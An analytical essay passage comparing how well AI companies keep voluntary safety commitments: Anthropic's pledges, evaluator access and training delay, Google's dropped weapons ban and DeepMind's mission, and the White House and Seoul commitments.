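Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its change log lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect, compared with four in the whole period before that. Frequent small changes aren't necessarily bad, but someone who wants to know what Anthropic is currently promising has to check every month or so, and in more than one document. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and complains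 that it has one document for the law and another "for real".

### The purpose in Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic's mission has changed much less than its pledge to pause. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to state a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company. Willison (2026) compared copies that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the stated purpose was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates, up to 2024, end instead with "for the long term benefit of humanity", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

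Almost the same words appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. So Anthropic reworded its purpose once in about five years, and the meaning stayed much the same. OpenAI changed its mission five times in nine tax returns. Anthropic had less reason to edit, since it was never a charity and never described itself as free from the need to make money.

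Vague wording would survive like this if the erosion prediction were right, but the legal form could also explain why it survived. Anthropic can issue a new version of its safety policy whenever its leaders approve one, but to change its certificate, it has to follow a legal procedure and file the result with the state. A fairer comparison would need a precise promise in the certificate or a vague one in the policy.

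The purpose clause has some legal effect. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of a public benefit corporation may balance stockholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. In his view, Elon Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

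But the clause gives directors permission more than instructions. Experts told La Nación that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a substantial holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares can be enough.

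The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) found the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus, along with a warning that the company "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose. Lawyers routinely put such warnings in prospectuses, so this one is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but it does make the mission even harder to break, because Anthropic hasn't guaranteed that it will succeed.

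The people most able to hold Anthropic to its purpose are close to the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements may protect the company from impatient investors, but they don't give outsiders a way to check whether it is keeping to its purpose.

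Anthropic has also made numerical promises about money, which are easier to test. La Nación reports that the company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A listed company has to account for its shares, so outsiders should be able to check the stock pledge. The founders' pledge will be harder to check unless they say when they will give the money away and what date they are using to measure their wealth.

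### The reported promise not to push the frontier

People who dealt with Anthropic in its early years have said they understood that it would keep up with the most capable models but not push the frontier forward. This matters a great deal to some of them because they worked for the company or supported it on that basis. Their evidence is their memory of what its leaders told them. Anthropic doesn't appear to have ever published this as a promise.

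Some of the related statements from 2023 are in tension. In March, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. In September, it said that working with frontier models was "an essential ingredient" of its research on reducing risk. In October, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the founders' belief that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and sales.

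A company could hold all of these views. It might train a model as good as the best on the market, study it, and not release anything better. But if it also wanted to lead commercially, it could hardly avoid releasing better models than its rivals. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" because a leading company can pull others harder towards safer practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He doesn't mention any promise to stay behind.

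We can't say whether Anthropic broke the understanding, because we don't know what anyone promised. "We don't want to push the frontier" is easy to confuse with "we will not push the frontier" in conversation, and people who later felt let down may remember the firmer version. Anthropic's leaders may also have said something quite definite that suited their listeners. Either way, the company could abandon the idea without retracting a written statement or explaining the change. Even a vague written promise would have given us something to compare with the models Anthropic later released.

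### Outside evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators employee-like access. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

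The promise is fairly specific about what evaluators will do but leaves out how many there will be and what they will be allowed to see. On 15 October, about a month after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR had begun work on those terms.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control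 over what reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the talks.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the labs have not given full employee-like access, in order to protect their intellectual property. That seems a little harsh on Anthropic, since plenty of employees at a secretive company can't see the design of its models either. But Amodei promised help with assessing "training pipelines and processes", which may be difficult to assess without knowing what is being trained.

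METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the September pledge, so it shouldn't count as a test of it.

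McCandlish has a point about the roadmap, and METR's readers are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's word. But they now have to trust METR, which Anthropic chose. Reuters' experts raised the same concern about all the labs' evaluators. A regulator could remove this concern by choosing the evaluators itself, as bank regulators do.

### The training delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident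 had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The six-week delay may well be a real sacrifice. Amodei argues in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but they had another reason to buy. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that follow those indexes had to own the stock.

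Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since nobody else saw the November date or will see training begin. The post also points out that the delay wasn't new. Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently postponed pre-training a new model "for more than a month". The blogger sees this as good public relations, but also as a reason to believe that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, securities law may make some of its claims more trustworthy than a blog post, even if nobody can inspect the training schedule.

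The delay looks a lot like the kind of pause that Anthropic promised in 2023, because the company held back a new model while it improved its safeguards. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, and probably gave up a good part of its lead. By then, the promise to pause would be counted as gone in a tally of surviving promises. A company can evidently keep doing something after it stops promising to, but it then decides for itself when to start and stop.

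The 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help develop its successors is a standing rule, unlike the delay. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one.

The wait affects recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic badly wants. As Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic puts it at the core of its business plan and says it will lose to its rivals without it. He also understood that Anthropic would bring in evaluators on its own but would take its other pacing measures only if the whole industry joined in. The wait goes somewhat further than that, because Anthropic adopted it alone.

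The 14-day wait is also short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, 48 days later. A 14-day wait would cover about 29 percent of that gap, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would exceed it. Release dates are only a rough guide to when Anthropic finishes training its models. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also end the wait without contradicting him.

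Outsiders would need different evidence to check each of these promises.

| Promise | Who can check it now | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access for evaluators | Anyone can see that METR has started, but only METR knows what Anthropic has refused to show it | A regular public list from METR of the access it asked for and didn't get |
| A delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic's staff, and METR if it sees the schedule | The original plan, dated, and the day that pre-training begins |
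| The 14-day wait | Anthropic's staff, and METR if it sees how staff use new models | The date training ended and a log of every job that used the model in the next two weeks |

As Tech Trenches notes, Amodei writes in his essay that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". METR already works at Anthropic, so Anthropic could easily ask it to confirm both the delay and the wait.

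Amodei makes one more promise in the same essay, in brackets. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This addresses the same situation as the old pause clause, but without the levels, the tests or the list of safeguards. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and thinks that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong, or why he would then stop. The condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody else can tell whether it has been met.

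## Google's ban on weapons work, and DeepMind's mission

Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons didn't depend on what its competitors did or what its leaders believed about the risks. It applied from the day Google published it and stayed on its website for almost seven years, far longer than Anthropic's promise to pause. In February 2025 Google removed it but kept most of the vaguer language around it. Supporters of either prediction can therefore cite this case, and judging who has the better claim requires a closer look at the promise's wording and Google's contracts.

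### The four exclusions

Google published the exclusions about a week after saying, under pressure from its staff, that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

| What Google would not "design or deploy" | Specificity | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | Low, because Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Low, because Google did the weighing in private |
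| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to cause or "directly facilitate" injury | Fairly high for a finished weapon, much lower for software that helps someone aim one | Partial, because outsiders can see an announced contract but not what the customer does with the software |
| Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Fairly low, because Google named an activity but not the norms or who interprets them | Low, because customers rarely disclose their surveillance |
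| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights | Low, and only the purpose counts, not the effect | Low, because outsiders would have to establish what a technology was for |

The weapons line was the most precise of the four, but it is unclear whether it covered even Project Maven. The software labelled objects in drone footage, and Google said the work was for "non-offensive purposes". A lawyer for Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling footage is to save analysts' time. An opponent would reply that such software directly facilitates injury because it finds targets.

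Google kept some leeway in the same post. It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. When judging a possible use, it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. A company that sells the same cloud service to a supermarket and an army could therefore say that it had designed nothing for the army. Google also warned readers that the list might change by announcing a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

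### Contracts while the ban stood

The best evidence that the exclusions constrained Google comes from October 2018, a few months after they were adopted, when the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over the company's military work, credits the principles for that decision. Google said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles, but also that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google may have given up less than the contract's maximum value suggests.

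Google never stopped seeking military customers. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers for a later cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The contract was consistent with the exclusions because cloud storage isn't a weapon, but it means Google was moving back towards defence work more than two years before it changed the text.

The most serious accusations concerned Israel. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, called Project Nimbus. Google said this work did not involve highly sensitive or classified tasks, or military ones "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Some employees didn't believe this. In April 2024, after sit-ins at its offices, Google fired more than 50 workers, according to a group representing them.

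The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes an alleged breach. In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help making Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the sender later said the problem had resolved itself. A former employee complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that this broke both the weapons and surveillance exclusions.

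Google replied that it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. It added that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. According to the Post, Google's video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. If those prices applied, $200 would have bought about 1,300 more minutes, for a total of nearly 39 hours of video a month. That is too little to support a war, but enough to test a system before using it more widely.

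Outsiders can't settle this dispute. They know about the support request only because someone leaked internal documents, and the documents don't show what the sender did with the results. The whistleblower links the request to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether answering a support ticket counts as "deploying" AI in a weapon. By the standard of *kept in conduct*, the fairest verdict is that nobody has proved a breach of the exclusions and that Google made it very hard to prove one.

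The complaint suggests one way a voluntary pledge can gain legal force. The whistleblower argues that Google misled investors by contradicting AI policies it had repeated in federal filings. The SEC has not said whether it is investigating. Such a complaint would be hard to bring about a promise to be "socially beneficial".

### What Google removed in February 2025

Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, compared Google's new principles page with an archived copy from 30 January 2025, which still listed all four exclusions. Google had removed them by 4 February. In the middle of a post about its annual responsibility report, Google's *Responsible AI*, the company said it was updating the principles to focus on "three core tenets" (bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress). It did not mention that it had deleted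 the exclusions.

| 2018 exclusion | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Overall harm | A promise to pursue uses whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Nothing |
| International law and human rights | A promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with "widely accepted principles" of both |

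In 2018, Google's exclusions applied "in addition to" its test of benefits against risks, so on paper it could not build a weapon merely because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Under the new principles, it can. The test itself barely changed. Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* draws attention to the word "likely" in the new version, but Google had already promised in 2018 to proceed where the "overall likely benefits" substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

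Google gave several reasons for the update. AI had gone from a niche research topic to a technology that billions of people use, and international bodies such as the G7 had published their own principles. Google also cited a global competition for AI leadership. It believed that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive and a coauthor of the post, said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that capable models were now widely available, so Google's refusal to supply one would achieve less than before, and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still thought that nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. He said Google could help most with defence against cyber and biological attacks.

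The point about availability is reasonable. If an army can download a good model for free, Google prevents very little by refusing to sell it a slightly better one. But Hassabis's examples of useful work don't explain the deletion. In 2018, Google had listed cybersecurity as military work it would continue, and nothing in the exclusions stopped it from helping to detect an engineered virus. Google needed to remove the weapons line only if it wanted to do work the line might forbid, or to stop people asking whether it was doing such work.

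Hassabis also denied any fundamental change, telling Perrigo (2025) in April 2025, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner (2026), in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, replies that Hassabis can't both announce the removal of two prohibitions and say that nothing has changed. In his longer essay, Turner argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't reason their way around it when breaking it looks worthwhile. By that definition, a promise to weigh each case isn't a principle, because no one could ever show that Google had violated it.

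Turner has the stronger argument. Hassabis is right that the weighing test is old, but he treats it as if it had been the whole document.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change, and *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, called it a broken promise. Reporters noticed the deletion within a day, whereas about three months passed before anyone publicly pointed out that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission. People are much more likely to notice the removal of a whole list headed "applications we will not pursue" than the removal of a single word. But Google doesn't appear to have lost an important customer because of the criticism, and it didn't restore any of the text.

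### Google's defence work since the removal

Google's military business grew quickly after the change. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its employees, with Gemini as its first AI system. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for a workforce of about three million, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). Both covered unclassified work, and much of it was probably office work that the 2018 exclusions would have allowed.

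Google took a larger step at the end of April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had just signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays the main terms. The system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

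Some news reports treated the first of those terms as a ban. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the term has no legal force, because a customer doesn't breach a contract by ignoring a statement of what the product is intended for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

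According to The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Google spokesperson said the company still backed a "consensus" against two uses of AI, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that people don't appropriately oversee. This is much narrower than Google's 2018 position, which ruled out all weapons, as well as surveillance anywhere that broke international norms.

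Google could have argued that the new contract didn't breach the old exclusions, because it says it provides access to its commercial models and does no custom development, and the principal purpose of those models isn't to injure anyone. The more serious problem is that, if the weapons exclusion were still in force, Google might no longer be able to check whether it was complying. The employees wrote in their letter that classified contracts prevent even Google's own representatives from knowing how the military uses the technology.

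In one case, however, Google partly kept to its pledge after dropping it, as Anthropic did with its training delay. Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its submission was among those selected. It then withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw. The 2018 text would probably have forbidden the work that Google proposed, but people at the company were able to stop it without that text.

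Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing". It may have preferred not to tell the Pentagon that it had ethical objections. Turner's longer essay quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018, and they worried that it could "bow out again".

The visibility argument assumes that the people watching want the company to keep its word. In 2018 Google's own engineers had the most influence over the company, and they wanted the ban. By 2026 the Pentagon, as a customer, wanted the ban gone. It had just labelled Anthropic, one of its suppliers, a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products after Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

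The employees had also lost much of their influence. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs made people more cautious. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, while the 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures a week after the deal. Some employees still resigned. Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, reported in June that a Google director had left over the military contracts. There is no public sign that any of this changed the deal.

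### DeepMind's mission and its firmer promises

DeepMind's mission became more cautious over the same period. In the early 2010s its founders said they would "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. By the early 2020s the mission was to solve intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". Since the merger with Google Brain in 2023, it has been to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". DeepMind also made two much firmer promises about military work.

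| Wording | Date | Has anyone shown that conduct violated it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Solve intelligence", then everything else | Early 2010s | No, because it sets a goal and rules nothing out |
| Solve intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity" | By the early 2020s | No |
| "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Since 2023 | No, although staff have accused the company of acting against it |
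| No DeepMind technology for "military or intelligence purposes" | 2014, as a term of the sale to Google | Google now does what the term ruled out, though the parties may have ended the term first |
| Not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons | 2018, in a public pledge | Not publicly |

Google DeepMind added "responsibly" to its mission less than two years before Google deleted the weapons ban, so anyone who judged DeepMind by its mission statement would have thought it was becoming more careful about how its technology was used. The employees who opposed the classified contract wrote that they wanted "to see AI benefit humanity", while Hassabis calls helping the West with cyber defence and biosecurity a "moral duty". Both sides can cite the mission in support, so it can't settle their disagreement.

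The 2014 promise was the most demanding of these texts. According to Hassabis, it covered every military and intelligence use of anything that came out of DeepMind, with no exception for cybersecurity or search and rescue. But the promise was part of a private agreement, and after the sale Google owned the company it had made the promise to. When Perrigo told Hassabis that Google now sells DeepMind's technology to the US and Israeli militaries, Hassabis didn't dispute it. He said that "we've updated things" to account for a more dangerous world.

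No outsider seems to know exactly when the 2014 promise ended, but we can date the end of Google's public exclusions to within five days. We would expect this difference from the visibility argument, since a company can let a private term lapse but has to withdraw a public list openly, or at least where people can compare versions.

Google can't edit the 2018 pledge, because DeepMind signed it alongside many other organisations and individuals, and it was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology. Turner thinks the classified contract appears to violate the pledge, since Google has given up its power to restrict the models it supplies, which are its best, to a military that wants autonomous weapons. To the defence that failing to prohibit something isn't the same as supporting it, Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility".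 That is a fair moral point, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used Gemini to develop or operate such a weapon.

### Wording or military demand

The exclusions lasted from June 2018 to February 2025, which gives the visibility prediction some support, and in the early years Google seems to have turned down at least some work because of them. However, keeping them probably cost Google little revenue for most of that time. Before large language models became useful, armies had fewer reasons to want Google's AI, and Google's consumer business was growing without defence contracts. The exclusions' survival therefore isn't strong evidence that public scrutiny was protecting them.

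What Google kept fits the erosion prediction. It removed the weapons ban, the most precise line on the list, and kept the test of benefits against risks and the reference to international law. Google still called its AI Principles its "north star standards" in its February 2026 progress report, as PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* noted. It did not need to delete the vague parts, because it could sign a classified contract and still say it had weighed the benefits.

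But the surveillance line doesn't fit this account very well. "Internationally accepted norms" is about as vague as "widely accepted principles of international law". Google could have kept the surveillance line and argued about which norms apply, but it deleted that line and kept the one about international law. The two deleted lines were the ones that named something defence and intelligence agencies buy, and only one of them was precise.

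This favours the simpler alternative, that demand for military AI made the ban expensive and Google dropped whatever stood in the way. The timing also fits. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies that November. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* points out that defence contractors such as Anduril and Palantir had taken up work that Google would not do. Each move made Google's abstention look less effective and more costly.

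The direct revenue can't have been Google's main reason for changing its principles, though. IBTimes UK reports that the Pentagon's deals with the major labs were worth up to $200 million each. Google's parent company took in roughly $400 billion in 2025, so a deal of that size would be about 0.05 percent of that year's revenue. Google more likely cared about its standing with the US government, which is a large customer and was also suing Google over its market power. The Pentagon's later treatment of Anthropic gave every lab a reason to worry about that standing, but it came a year after Google changed its principles, so it can't explain the original decision.

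The wording still mattered, even though demand made every line on the list harder to keep. Google could meet that demand and keep to the line on international law by interpreting it generously. That would have been much harder with a line that began with the word "weapons", since a reporter or an employee would have quoted it at every new contract. The surveillance line may have gone for the same reason, since its subject was easy to recognise even though its standard was vague. If so, the exclusions were vulnerable partly because people could see when Google might be breaking them, and Google removed the text before it signed the contracts that would have tested it most.

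## Commitments made to governments: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Google could delete its weapons ban in a day because it had written the ban itself and kept it on its own website. A promise to a government should be harder to drop, because officials have their own copy and can respond to a broken promise by passing a law. AI companies have made two large sets of such promises, to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Both mix precise commitments with vague ones, so we can compare promises that the same companies made on the same day.

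### The White House scorecard

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having testers attack them in search of dangerous flaws, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-made images and sound, and report publicly on their models. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

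The White House published the voluntary commitments, but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists them as enacted by the private sector (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but not these commitments.

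Much of the wording was vague. The White House's fact sheet on the September round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes security testing before release, done partly by independent experts. It would be hard to tell from this whether a company that hired two experts for a week had done enough.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text. They looked for evidence that each company had satisfied each indicator, counting only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and not leaks or news reports.

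Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and to doubts about how the commitments applied to particular companies. The threat of being caught breaking a commitment can't be very strong if two people with the same documents often disagree about whether a company kept it.

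The companies scored about 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments differed more than one might expect.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
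| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The labelling score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and Wang and colleagues counted them as passing by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

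The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. Only the first fits the text's report that 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent. Even if the other five had all scored 66.7 percent, the average would be only 20.8 percent. The higher figure comes from giving Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, while the text counts it among the zeros.

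A low score is stronger evidence of poor practice for some commitments than for others. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, so a zero there is weak evidence that it guards them badly. But a bounty for reporting flaws works only if people know about it. If researchers search a company's website and can't find one, the company probably doesn't have a useful one. The 34 percent for rewards is therefore more worrying than the 17 percent for security.

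### Precise and vague commitments compared

The indicators can also be used to roughly separate specificity from verifiability. The comparison below is based on a quick reading of the wording in Wang and colleagues' appendix. They did not make this comparison themselves, and another reader would classify a few indicators differently.

An indicator counts as precise if it describes an act that people could recognise without deciding how much of it is enough. Adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty is precise, while "advancing privacy" is vague. An indicator counts as public if it describes something companies normally do openly, such as publishing a report or running a training course. The comparison excludes the four indicators on labelling, because so many companies passed them by default, and counts Palantir as failing on security.

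| | Usually done in public | Usually done inside the company or in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | 62% (10 indicators, such as reporting a model's limitations) | 26% (5 indicators, such as limiting access to weights to staff who need it) |
| **Vague** | 52% (6 indicators, such as protecting children) | 30% (5 indicators, such as empowering trust and safety teams) |

Precision makes little difference in this table. Companies did somewhat better on precise commitments than on vague ones when the conduct was public, and slightly worse when it was not. Across both columns, the precise indicators average 50 percent and the vague ones 42 percent.

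Even that gap depends on two easy indicators that every company passed. One was to join a forum for sharing standards, which all 16 satisfied by belonging to the same government-run consortium. The other was to report what their models can do, which any company with a model to sell will do anyway. Without those two, the average for precise indicators falls to 42 percent, the same as for vague ones. (This is a harsh test, since it removes the easiest items from one side only. The vague group includes an indicator that no company passed, on helping citizens understand AI, and without it the vague average rises to 46 percent.)

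The difference between the columns is much larger, at 58 percent for public conduct and 28 percent for internal conduct. The scoring method makes a gap like this almost inevitable, because a company got no credit for anything it hadn't disclosed. A company with excellent security and a policy of never discussing it would score zero on security. The scores therefore can't be used to determine whether companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check, since they partly measure whether outsiders can check.

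Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they were doing. They argue that the companies could still have disclosed more without any downside, since at least one company provided evidence for every indicator on security.

Detection bias also affects the comparison between precise and vague commitments, because the researchers had to be lenient when the wording gave them no clear test to apply. They gave a company credit for constructive steps even if it was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers could be stricter with a precise indicator. Salesforce got no credit for its bug bounty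 because it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The researchers did not always interpret vague wording leniently. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI still failed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The researchers decided that the fund covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact.

The selection effect probably explains some of the results too. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the companies had pledged to do. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so we don't know how much any of them changed.

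The scorecard also records only a single date, which limits its use for judging which promises last. It can show that evidence was missing at the end of 2024, but not whether a company had kept a commitment for a year and then given up.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai.

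Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That part of the pledge specified who would do what and by when, and anyone could check online whether it had been kept. The promises about the framework's contents were much less specific. Companies would set thresholds at which risks became "intolerable" and explain how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below those thresholds.

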